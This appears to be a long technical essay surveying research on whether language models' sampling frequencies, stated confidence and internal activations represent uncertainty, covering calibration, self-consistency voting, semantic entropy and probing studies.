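When they asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. When they asked for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it returned A all 200 times, a distance of 0.3 from the requested distribution. When they swapped the probabilities, it returned B all 200 times. So the model used the stated probabilities, but only to pick the likelier option, much as people do with the painted die.

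The average distance over five targets was 0.52. Warnings, examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.43 at best. One prompt had the model write a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and use it to look up the answer, which is how a decoder draws tokens. For the 70/30 target, the model's $u$ never exceeded 0.65, so the answer was always A.

When Jang and colleagues instead asked for a description of the distribution, either as a list of 20 draws or as explicit probabilities, the average distance was only 0.03. But the prompt stated the target, so the model only had to reproduce it. Their survey experiment is a better test because GPT-4o had to supply the figures itself. On 100 opinion questions, its descriptions were at a distance of 0.22 from the real survey results, compared with 0.46 for answers pooled over 100 simulated respondents.

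The lists of 20 weren't really collections of draws, either. Ten lists for the same target came out in nearly the same order, and the coin flips tended to alternate. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, looked at the probabilities behind longer lists. At each step, models such as Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek-v3 typically gave one number a probability above 0.9, yet the finished list roughly followed the target. The model apparently chooses whichever number is due, given the list so far. Chance contributes little to such a list, which is closer to a parametric code written out in text. (GPT-4o and Mistral-Small spread their probabilities more at each step.)

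### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

In the 70/30 task, the scores of A and B differed by more than 14 nats. A gap of 14 nats makes A over a million times as likely as B. Temperature divides the gap, and the target requires a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$, so

$$T = \frac{14}{0.85} \approx 17.$$

OpenAI's API allows a maximum temperature of 2, at which B would appear about once in 1,100 draws. A temperature of 17 would also boost every irrelevant token. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 other tokens, each 30 nats below A. At $T=17$, each would have 0.17 times the weight of A, and together they would leave A or B appearing only about once in 6,000 draws. Other targets would need different temperatures, and no finite temperature gives a 50/50 split if the two scores differ at all. The instruction itself widened the gap between A and B, which was only 6.5 nats without it.

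### What post-training changes

Jang and colleagues traced much of the collapse to post-training. They measured the average distance from the target in OLMo-2, whose intermediate versions are public. It was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Only the base model saw three worked examples in its prompt, which could explain part of the difference. But the distance also rose when the researchers kept the prompt fixed and added the weight changes from training on example answers in increasing amounts.

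Further training on data other than instructions didn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, made by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens of such data, had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version. But in all three families that Jang and colleagues compared, even the base model was at a distance of 0.30 or more from both of the targets that gave five options unequal probabilities.

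The collapse also varies a lot between post-trained models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 as its random integer every time. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different integers in 200 calls, and none appeared in more than 11% of them. When the target for the likelier option was 70%, GPT-5.4 chose it 77% of the time. Both models are newer than GPT-4o, so there is no simple trend over time. GPT-5.4 shows that post-training doesn't have to remove nearly all the variation.

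### Three reasons for answers to differ

None of the instructed targets involves a fact that the model could be uncertain about. When asked for a random integer, a model that always outputs 42 has settled on one of a hundred acceptable answers, without being certain that 42 is correct. Chat models do the same when they commit to a topic before generating the first token. The collapse therefore doesn't show whether samples would reflect uncertainty about a fact such as the year of a treaty.

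Answers to the same prompt can differ because the model is uncertain, because several answers are acceptable, or because it words one answer in several ways. Wording is the easiest to remove. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, group responses with the same meaning by hand before they count them, and they warn that the grouping itself needs checking. If $Y$ is the text of an answer and $M$ its meaning, the entropy splits into two parts:

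$$H(Y)=H(M)+H(Y\mid M).$$

A model that always answers "Paris", in three equally likely wordings, has an entropy of 1.58 bits, all of it in the second term. (Semantic entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, keeps only the first.)

Grouping answers can't separate uncertainty from free choice. Garcia-Lorite and Merino had a model classify borrowers and recommend music albums. Ten equally frequent albums have an entropy of 3.3 bits, and so do ten equally frequent guesses at the year of a treaty. But all ten albums may be good recommendations, while at most one of the years is right. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what kind of question it was, or asking the model whether it would accept each of the other answers.

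Repeated runs can also miss variation that a small change to the prompt would reveal. In the survey experiment, Jang and colleagues tested pairs of a simulated respondent and a question, and 57% of the pairs produced the same answer in all 50 runs. Rephrasing the question and reordering the options raised the average entropy by 0.42 nats and, on the full set of questions, cut the distance from the real results from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. A respondent with a settled opinion wouldn't change it because the options were in a different order. Getting the same answer in every run may therefore describe the model's response to one prompt better than its belief about the subject.

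### Are frequent answers right more often?

For factual questions, the natural test is *calibration*. If answer frequencies work as degrees of belief, then on questions where a model's most frequent answer appears in about 70% of its runs, that answer should be right about 70% of the time.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in over 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on both trivia and mathematics, and models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones.

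This is surprising, because base models only learn to predict the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by asking what a miscalibrated model could gain. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a model gives its favourite 70% of the time on questions where the favourite is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3=0.696\text{ nats},$$

and cutting the frequency to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pre-training finds such easy savings, provided the model can tell from the question alone how its answers are likely to be divided.

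The explanation predicts that calibration may fail in two cases, and calibration did fail in both. One is when training rewards a model for good answers instead of for predicting text. A version of Mistral-7B trained only on example answers was fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences made its calibration much worse. Instruction-tuned models were usually overconfident.

The other is reasoning, where a model often can't foresee its answer. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On one set of school problems, their most frequent answer was almost always right but had only a weak lead. Suppose 55% of traces reach the right answer and the rest reach various wrong ones. Anyone who sees 50 such traces should be nearly certain of the leading answer, so the other 45% measures how often a single derivation goes wrong, not doubt about the answer.

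Calibration is limited evidence of what a model believes. If a model's most frequent answer is right on 60% of questions, and it gives that answer 60% of the time on every question, it is perfectly calibrated even though its answer frequencies don't distinguish hard questions from easy ones. Good calibration also depends on the questions resembling the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on common misconceptions, where a base model may repeat an error about as often as people write it.

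### Can stated confidence take the place of samples?

If post-training distorts how often a model gives each answer but not how it describes its beliefs, a tuned model might believe what it says it believes. Multiple-choice questions let researchers compare these descriptions with sampling frequencies, because the probability of each answer letter is also its sampling frequency at temperature 1. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a set of exam questions. It grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. This *calibration error* is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

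| Model | Base, letter probabilities | Chat, letter probabilities | Chat, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

The chat models' stated percentages were worse calibrated than their letter probabilities in every case. But the comparison puts stated confidence at a disadvantage. Letter probabilities must sum to 1 across the four options, while the researchers asked for a separate percentage for each option, including the three wrong ones, as though the model had chosen it. A model that says 90% every time has an error of 0.65, since only a quarter of the options are right. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, had found in 2023 that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated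 than their token probabilities.

A bigger problem for the idea that descriptions are beliefs is that the stated percentage depended on who seemed to have given the answer. It was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's. Either percentage might be a reasonable degree of belief, but the model can't hold both about the same answer on the same evidence.

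Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers doesn't fix overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way, and the model's calibration error on AIME 2024 rose from 0.312 to 0.362 as it grew more confident, including on problems it got wrong. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that calibration needs its own training signal, and its method for adding one improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming.

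Puri and colleagues describe an approach in which the model states a confidence $q$ with its answer and the reward depends on both. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, a reward of this type is $c-(q-c)^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2,$$

which is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. If Canberra has a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3, the best policy is to answer Canberra every time (for 0.49 instead of 0.09) and to state 70% confidence. Every rollout then gives the same answer, and the uncertainty appears only in the description. This is the pattern that GPT-4o showed on instructed targets, but here it is the best response to the reward rather than a failure.

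Sample frequencies are therefore easiest to defend as degrees of belief when a base model answers short factual questions directly, although even then each rollout acts on a single sample. A tuned model's frequencies are usually too extreme to be degrees of belief, but they can still help to tell right answers from wrong ones, as they did in Podolak and Verma's experiment. A tuned model's stated confidence is a better candidate if training rewarded accurate confidence and the stated number stays the same when the answer is moved to the user's turn. Many chat models fit neither case, so neither their answer frequencies nor their stated percentages can be taken at face value as degrees of belief.

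## What can read a set of parallel generations?

If seven of ten separate runs answer Canberra and three answer Sydney, only a reader that collects all ten answers can detect the split. That reader can be a few lines of code, the model with the answers pasted into its prompt, or a network whose runs exchange activations during generation.

### Counting the answers

The simplest reader is a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it under the name *self-consistency* in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. A program samples $m$ chains of thought, extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each, discards the reasoning and returns the most frequent answer,

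$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each answer by the probability of its text, adjusted for length, gave almost the same result.

*Semantic entropy* measures how far the answers spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used ten samples per question:

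1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A second model checks pairs of answers, and the program groups two answers together if each implies the other.
3. The program computes the entropy $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$.

Ten differently worded answers about Australia's capital might include six that mean Canberra, three that mean Sydney and one that means Melbourne. A vote over these groups selects Canberra, and the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. Grouping the answers by exact wording would give an entropy of 2.30 nats.

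Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, predicted wrong answers with an average ROC-AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact wording. Grouping errors can make a correct answer look uncertain, as in one example where the method separated "1 October 1998" from "1998".

A vote over the samples returns the same answer whether the split is 51 to 49 or 100 to 0, so it discards the uncertainty. A program that declines to answer when semantic entropy is high acts on the uncertainty, which meets the minimum requirement Haefner and colleagues set for a representation.

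### How many runs are enough?

If an answer has probability $p$, the standard error of its estimated probability after $n$ runs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p=0.5$ this is 0.16 after ten runs, and halving it takes forty runs. An answer with a probability of 5% fails to appear in ten runs about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10}=0.60$. It takes 59 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

Missing answers also make the entropy too low. If ten answers are equally likely, the true entropy is 2.30 nats, but the entropy computed from ten runs averages 1.77. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same bias in language models and corrected for it with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. In the Canberra example, one answer in ten appeared only once, so the estimated total probability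 of unseen answers is about 10%. On a set of biomedical questions, their version of the correction roughly halved the mean squared error of ten-run estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.68 to 0.80, measured against the entropy from 100 runs.

### When the runs agree on a mistake

More runs reduce the noise, but they can't correct an answer that the model itself favours. Say the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong answer has 0.6. One run is right 40% of the time, a vote of ten runs 27% of the time (with ties broken at random), and a vote of a hundred about 2% of the time. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that if the right answer has probability $p_1$ and some wrong answer has a higher probability $p_k$, then

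$$P(\text{the vote is right}) \le e^{-N(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1})^2},$$

which shrinks to zero as the number of runs $N$ grows.

On hard questions, voting often makes a correct answer less likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a vote over 64 samples with a single sample on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly (from 34% to 37% for Qwen) because a few questions gained a lot. Restricting the vote to questions where the first eight samples disagreed didn't improve accuracy. Even where Qwen's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

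In the worst case, every run gives the same wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined errors where all 15 samples matched the model's greedy answer. The samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.5, which makes agreement more likely. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy separated correct answers from these consistent errors with an ROC-AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.88 for errors that varied between runs. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the consistent ones. Different models rarely share these consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. So a few answers from another model may be more informative than hundreds more from the same one.

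Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, which isolates the effect of reasoning because the weights stay the same. On competition mathematics, two wrong answers to the same problem from the 8-billion-parameter model coincided 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy on mathematics with or without reasoning.

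Since that gap is now small on many benchmarks, voting helps less than it did in 2022. Althoubi measured a gain of 1.1 percentage points from eight samples for reasoning models on one set of problems, and *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains level off early and sometimes reverse. Althoubi also tried seven methods of weighting the votes by the model's confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote.

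### Giving the model its own samples

The model itself can also read the answers if a program pastes them into a new prompt. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can summarize their own answer distribution, with and without seeing samples, in a sentence such as "It's probably Paris, but it could be Marseille".

Their metric, SelfReflect, checks whether a summary $S$ is as informative as 50 sampled answers $A$. The researchers draw a fresh answer $B$ from the model and hide one word, $B_i$. A judge model then predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. The score is the average distance between the two predictions,

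$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{W}\big(p_J(B_i\mid S,B_{-i}),\; p_J(B_i\mid A,B_{-i})\big)\Big],$$

where $p_J$ is the judge's probability, $B_{-i}$ is the rest of the answer, and $\mathcal{W}$ measures how much probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other. If the judge gives "Paris" 98% after reading an overconfident summary and 75% after reading the samples, at least 0.23 has to move. Lower scores are better. The metric preferred a complete summary to one with some possibilities missing in 94% of cases.

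When models reasoned about their possible answers and then summarized them without samples, 13 of 16 scored worse than they did by giving the greedy answer. Four reasoning models did no better. When a program supplied 20 samples to summarize, 15 of the 16 models beat the greedy answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, the scores (in thousandths, lower is better) were 91 for the greedy answer, 96 for the summary without samples and 84 for the summary with samples. People who summarized this model's samples did about as well as the model.

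The greedy answer is hard to beat because it's a perfect summary when the model always gives the same answer, as Qwen2.5-72B did on half the questions. The unaided summaries often failed by listing too much, including alternatives that didn't appear in the samples on 36% of questions. The prompt asked for possible answers, and a model can list an answer as possible without ever giving it when sampled.

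The models can read their samples when given them, but they can't reliably describe the distribution without the samples. Their activations may still contain the distribution.

### Training a model to combine solutions

A model that reads full solutions can check the arguments as well as count the answers. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to read eight solutions to a problem and write a final one, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The training set included every group of solutions in which the most common answer was wrong, plus a smaller number of easy groups. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics competitions when Qwen3-1.7B wrote all eight solutions.

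| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 35.7% | 22.8% |
| Majority vote over eight | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Same reader without the training | 44.9% | 27.9% |
| Trained reader | 50.0% | 32.1% |
| At least one of the eight is correct | 61.4% | 44.3% |

The trained reader's advantage over voting was largest when the most common answer had few votes. When most of the solutions agreed, the two methods did about equally well.

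This reader may not treat the solutions as samples, though. If it finds one valid proof among eight attempts, it can ignore how often each answer appears. One could test this by duplicating some solutions, which changes the frequencies without adding new arguments, and checking whether the final answer changes.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, train the same model both to write the candidates and to combine them. The reward for writing depends on whether at least one of $k$ candidates is correct, which encourages variety, and the reward for combining depends on the final answer. They report that this outperforms existing methods of parallel reasoning.

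The writing reward also changes what the frequencies mean. Suppose X is right with probability 0.7 and Y with probability 0.3, and the model writes X with probability $q$. The expected reward for $k$ independent candidates is

$$0.7\,[1-(1-q)^k] + 0.3\,[1-q^k],$$

and it is highest when $q/(1-q) = (0.7/0.3)^{1/(k-1)}$. For $k=2$, this gives $q=0.7$, so the best policy matches the true probabilities exactly. For $k=8$ it gives $q=0.53$. The candidates would then suggest far more doubt than there is, and a plain vote over eight of them would pick Y 43% of the time. A reader trained together with the writer could learn to allow for this.

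### Runs that read each other

*Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations* (2025) describes Bridge, a method that lets several answers to the same prompt share activations as the model writes them. In the systems described so far, the runs finish before anything reads them. With Bridge, an activation in one run depends on tokens sampled in the others, so a single forward pass can respond to several draws. The method adds 2.8% to 5.1% to the parameter count and increases the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning by up to 39% in relative terms.

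The gain shows that the runs use information from each other, but it doesn't show that they respond to disagreement. It might come from one run picking up a useful intermediate result from another. Sharing also makes agreement weaker evidence. If ten connected runs all answer X, some may have taken the answer from others, and the standard error for independent runs no longer applies.

The design in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) could avoid this problem. Its threads can't read one another until a synchronization token appears, and then the main thread can read them all. If each thread answered the same question, the answers would stay independent until the model read them. In *Parallel Decoder Transformer* (2025), three threads exchange notes every 32 tokens but write different sections of one text, so comparing them doesn't show how uncertain any answer is.

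### Several answers in one generation

The multi-answer training of Puri and colleagues doesn't need repeated runs. The model writes $K$ different answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$ in one response, each with a confidence $q_i$. If $c_i$ is 1 when $a_i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i \;-\; \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2.$$

As in the reward for a single answer, the best $q_i$ is the probability that $a_i$ is correct.

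With $K=3$ and no confidence term, listing three diagnoses took 677 tokens, while three separate runs of a model trained to give one answer took 1,191. Over 30 answers per case, the lists contained about eight different diagnoses and the separate runs about four. Listing lowered the accuracy of the top diagnosis, as described earlier, but raised the accuracy of the first answer on short programming tasks from 29% to 49%.

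Adding the confidence term reduced the calibration error of the top diagnosis from 0.16 to 0.01. It worked less well on trivia questions from which the researchers had removed some of the necessary information. For those questions, the model's three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, but its confidences tended to add up to 1, as though one of the three had to be right.

The answers in such a list aren't samples, because the model is trained not to repeat an answer and frequency therefore carries no information. A list that gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30% is a parametric code written in text. The reward also compares the confidences with the correct answers, not with the model's own answer frequencies, so a well-trained model's confidence in an answer may differ from how often it would produce that answer.

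### Restarting one trace

Answers can also come from different points in a single trace. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) generated one greedy trace per problem, cut it at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and had the model finish the solution from each cut. The most frequent answer was usually at least as accurate as the original one, with gains of up to 13 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 10 on AIME 2025. The answers also varied less when the original answer was correct.

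Each of these competitions has 30 problems, so the largest gain was four problems. The baseline was a single answer, but a vote over independent runs would have been a fairer comparison. Each continuation could add as many as 8,192 tokens to a partial trace, while the original had to finish within 8,192, so the extra tokens may account for some of the gain.

The restarted answers come from different distributions. In the earlier two-token example, the model answers X with probability 0.62 from the prompt and 0.90 after writing $a$. Drawing one answer from each point gives X an average frequency of 0.76, which is above the 0.62 from the prompt. If the model sampled the trace, this error would cancel out over many traces, because some would contain $b$ and give an average of 0.41. A greedy trace always contains $a$, so the estimate stays too high.

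The draws aren't independent either. *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports results from sampling answers at 16 depths of each trace. Failures tended to occur together at some pairs of depths and tended not to at others, and the pattern varied between benchmarks. Sampling at several depths was an efficient way to get at least one correct answer, but that doesn't require answers to appear with the right frequencies.

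### Where the reader is

In a brain, the neurons that produce samples and the neurons that read them belong to the same animal, but when a script computes semantic entropy, only the sampler belongs to the model. This way of representing uncertainty therefore belongs to the system made up of the model and the script. The script differs from the decoder, which is also outside the network but draws tokens that count as the model's output. The decoder returns each token to the network, which can use it at the next step, whereas the result of a vote among generations normally goes straight to the user.

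Pasting the answers into a prompt lets the model read them, but other models can read them just as easily. The 1.7-billion-parameter reader that Zhao and colleagues trained also beat voting when the solutions came from the larger Qwen3-8B, scoring 60.7% on HMMT 2025 compared with 56.4% for voting. By contrast, only a network trained to use shared activations can read them. If the connected runs in Bridge were found to become less certain when the other runs disagreed, the model would be reading its own samples without a script to collect them.

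## Does a single activation already hold the distribution that sampling would show?

Every rollout from a prompt begins with the same forward pass, so if 70 of 100 rollouts answer Canberra, an activation in that pass might already determine the 70%. That would be a parametric code, and sampling would only be a slow way to read it from outside the model. To test this, researchers have to measure the answer distribution by resampling and then check whether they can predict it from one activation.

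### Measuring the distribution at every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a way to take the first measurement, called Forking Paths Analysis:

1. The model writes one response, the *base path*, typically with greedy decoding.
2. At each position $t$, a program finds up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%.
3. For each of these tokens $w$, the model writes 30 continuations of the text that ends in $w$.
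4. A second model extracts the final answer from every continuation.

The answers that follow token $w$ form a distribution $o_{t,w}$. Averaging these by the tokens' probabilities gives the answer distribution just before the draw,

$$o_t=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\,o_{t,w}.$$

In the earlier two-token example, the model answers X with probability 0.9 after $a$ and 0.2 after $b$, so the probability of X is 0.62 before either token is sampled. The greedy base path contains $a$, after which the probability of X is 0.9. A token that changes the answer distribution this much is called a *forking token*.

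The formula limits how far one token can move the distribution. If the base path's token $w^*$ has probability $p$, and $o_{t,\text{other}}$ is the average over the alternatives, then

$$o_{t,w^*}-o_t=(1-p)\,(o_{t,w^*}-o_{t,\text{other}}).$$

In the example this is $0.4\times 0.7=0.28$. No answer's probability can change by more than $1-p$, so a token that was 99% certain can change it by at most one percentage point. Chat models choose most of their tokens with near certainty, so the answer distribution should barely change along most of a response and jump in a few places. *Forking Fast* (2026), which looks for ways to do the analysis with less compute, describes this pattern when there are enough continuations. With few continuations, noise can look like a fork. For example, thirty continuations give a standard error of 0.09 when the true probability is 0.5.

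Bigelow and colleagues also weight each continuation by the probability of its text. At temperature 1, sampled texts already appear in proportion to their probability, so the weighting counts that probability twice. This resembles the whole-text sharpening described earlier, and it may make the measured distributions look more certain than a plain count of rollouts would.

To find forks automatically, Bigelow and colleagues compute the distance between each $o_t$ and the distribution at the start of the response. A statistical model then divides this series of distances into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates the probability of a break at every token. They count a response as forking if the data favour at least one break over none by a factor of more than 9. The method can miss some forks, because $o_t$ might stay at the same distance from the starting distribution when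 it switches from nearly all A to nearly all B.

The study tested GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of responses with a break, meaning an abrupt change in the likely final answer, ranged from 0% for tracking a flipped coin to 43% for exam questions and 63% for joining the last letters of names. In one response, the right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia", the first name of a different actress. Nearly all continuations after that ended in Mia Sara. The model's confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last. Other breaks came at tokens that looked unimportant, such as an opening bracket.

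Each response took about a million tokens to analyze. For example, a response of 200 tokens with an average of 1.5 eligible tokens per position needs 9,000 continuations, which at 100 tokens each comes to 900,000 tokens. The number of tokens grows with the square of the response's length, because a longer response has more positions and longer continuations. A 10,000-token reasoning trace would take over two billion tokens. If one activation held the same information, researchers could avoid generating nearly all of these tokens.

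### Predicting it from one activation

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for the distribution in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They ran Forking Paths Analysis on its answers to ten algebra word problems and trained a *linear probe*, a simple predictor that takes weighted sums of an activation's values, to output $o_t$ from the activation at token $t$. They scored the prediction $\hat o_t$ by its KL divergence from the measured distribution,

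$$\sum_a o_t(a)\ln\frac{o_t(a)}{\hat o_t(a)},$$

which is zero for a perfect prediction.

A probe could also succeed just because the text so far shows where the reasoning is heading. To control for this, Zur and colleagues ran the same text through another model, Gemma-2-2B, and trained a second probe to predict Llama's distribution from Gemma's activations.

| Prediction based on | KL loss |
|---|---|
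| Llama's own activations (layer 8) | 0.11 |
| Gemma's activations (layer 8) | 0.19 |
| The most common answer every time | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

A probe would get a loss of 0.11 by predicting 0.47 or 0.88 when the true split is 0.70 to 0.30. Gemma could also achieve most of the improvement over the baselines, so that part came from the text. The remaining difference of 0.08 is the evidence that Llama's activations hold information about its own future output that isn't in the text.

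That evidence is weak. Llama is the larger model and may be better at algebra, in which case its activations would also predict Gemma's answers better. Zur and colleagues didn't report the reverse comparison. They also tested the probes on held-out positions from the same ten texts. Since the distribution hardly changes between forks, a probe can do well at one token by matching it to its neighbours in the same stretch of text. A stricter test would use texts left out of the probe's training.

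The probes may also have had little uncertainty to predict. The KL loss of an even guess over $k$ answers is $\ln k$ minus the average entropy of the true distributions. If the loss is in nats, a loss of 1.53 implies an average entropy of about 0.08 nats for five possible answers, or 0.26 for six. Even 0.26 nats is only about the entropy of a 93% to 7% split. So a probe could score well mainly by identifying the most likely final answer, without distinguishing 70% from 90%.

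### Larger studies with simpler targets

No larger replication with the full distribution seems to have appeared by late 2026, but several studies have trained probes on simpler summaries of it. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that, across several models and tasks, probes can predict whether a model's sampled answers will have high or low semantic entropy. The probes work even at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates anything, and the result holds for models with 70 billion parameters. But such a probe doesn't recover the distribution, because it would give the same output for a model that answers Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30% as for one with those figures reversed.

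Other probes predict the answer instead of the spread. *Drop the Act* (2026) trained probes on labels obtained by making a model answer partway through its reasoning. Their ROC-AUC on held-out data ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 across four sets of tasks. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a probe that predicts a final yes-or-no answer from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the reasoning starts.

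Labels like these can teach a probe probabilities without any resampling. If a thousand prompts produce similar activations and 700 of the sampled answers are yes, the probe minimizes its expected cross-entropy by predicting a 0.7 probability of yes. But ROC-AUC measures only whether a probe ranks cases correctly, so a probe that turned every 0.7 into 0.99 and every 0.6 into 0.98 would get the same score. To show that an activation determines the distribution, researchers would have to compare the probe's probabilities with resampled frequencies, as Zur and colleagues did.

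In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, Seddik and Fard (2026) had five open models answer each problem in a set of hard reasoning tasks eight times. They tested whether the activation at the last input token showed if the eight answers differed in meaning. It did no better than the input embedding, which encodes only the question. Some questions are so obscure or ambiguous that anyone could guess the answers would vary, so a probe on activations at the end of a prompt may pick up on this without necessarily learning anything about the model's own uncertainty.

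### From decoding to use

A probe can find information that the model never uses, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out about its own probes. The output-entropy signal in G. and Lindsey's experiments is an example, since steering it barely changed the output. A signal doesn't meet even the minimum requirement for a representation unless some part of the model uses it as a measure of uncertainty.

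*Patching*, which copies an activation from one run into another, gives stronger evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied single activations from a chain of thought into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the activations from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B made the direct run produce the answer. So some activations hold an answer that another run can use. The experiment doesn't show whether any of them also hold the probability of that answer, such as 70%.

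Zur and colleagues also tried to change the distribution. They averaged Llama's activations over 500 responses that ended in a chosen answer, then subtracted the average over 500 that ended in another answer to get a steering vector. They added this vector to the activations from a given token onward, sampled ten continuations, and measured how much more often the chosen answer came up. In their main example, steering worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss" at token 114, and hardly at all afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, the increase at each token correlated with the answer's original probability there ($R=0.57$). They analyzed only four responses this way.

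They conclude that a model is easiest to steer while it is undecided, but a push that ignores uncertainty would produce the same correlation. For example, if steering always multiplied the odds of an answer by 4.5, an answer with a probability of 1% would rise to 4.3%, and one with a probability of 10% would rise to 33%. The likelier answer gains more simply because it started higher. The vector also came from near the end of the responses, where the answer had probably already appeared, so it may encode the answer itself rather than a degree of belief in it.

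*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples of a different intervention on Llama-3.2-3B. Weakening one direction in the activations that favours common words changed which token the model chose at a point where its solution could branch. In one problem, the model originally began its solution with "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and left the birthday host out of the count. With the direction weakened, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and got the answer right. The intervention changed a single choice between tokens, which is much less than changing a represented distribution over answers.

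### What a convincing test would look like

The tests that Lippl and colleagues proposed for brains are easier to run on language models. The first is for *source invariance*, meaning that uncertainty should be represented the same way whatever causes it. A language model may be 70% sure of an answer because the fact is obscure, the question is ambiguous or the calculation is long. To check for source invariance, one could train a probe on obscure facts and test it on ambiguous questions with the same measured answer distribution. If the probe fails, it was probably tracking obscurity instead of uncertainty.

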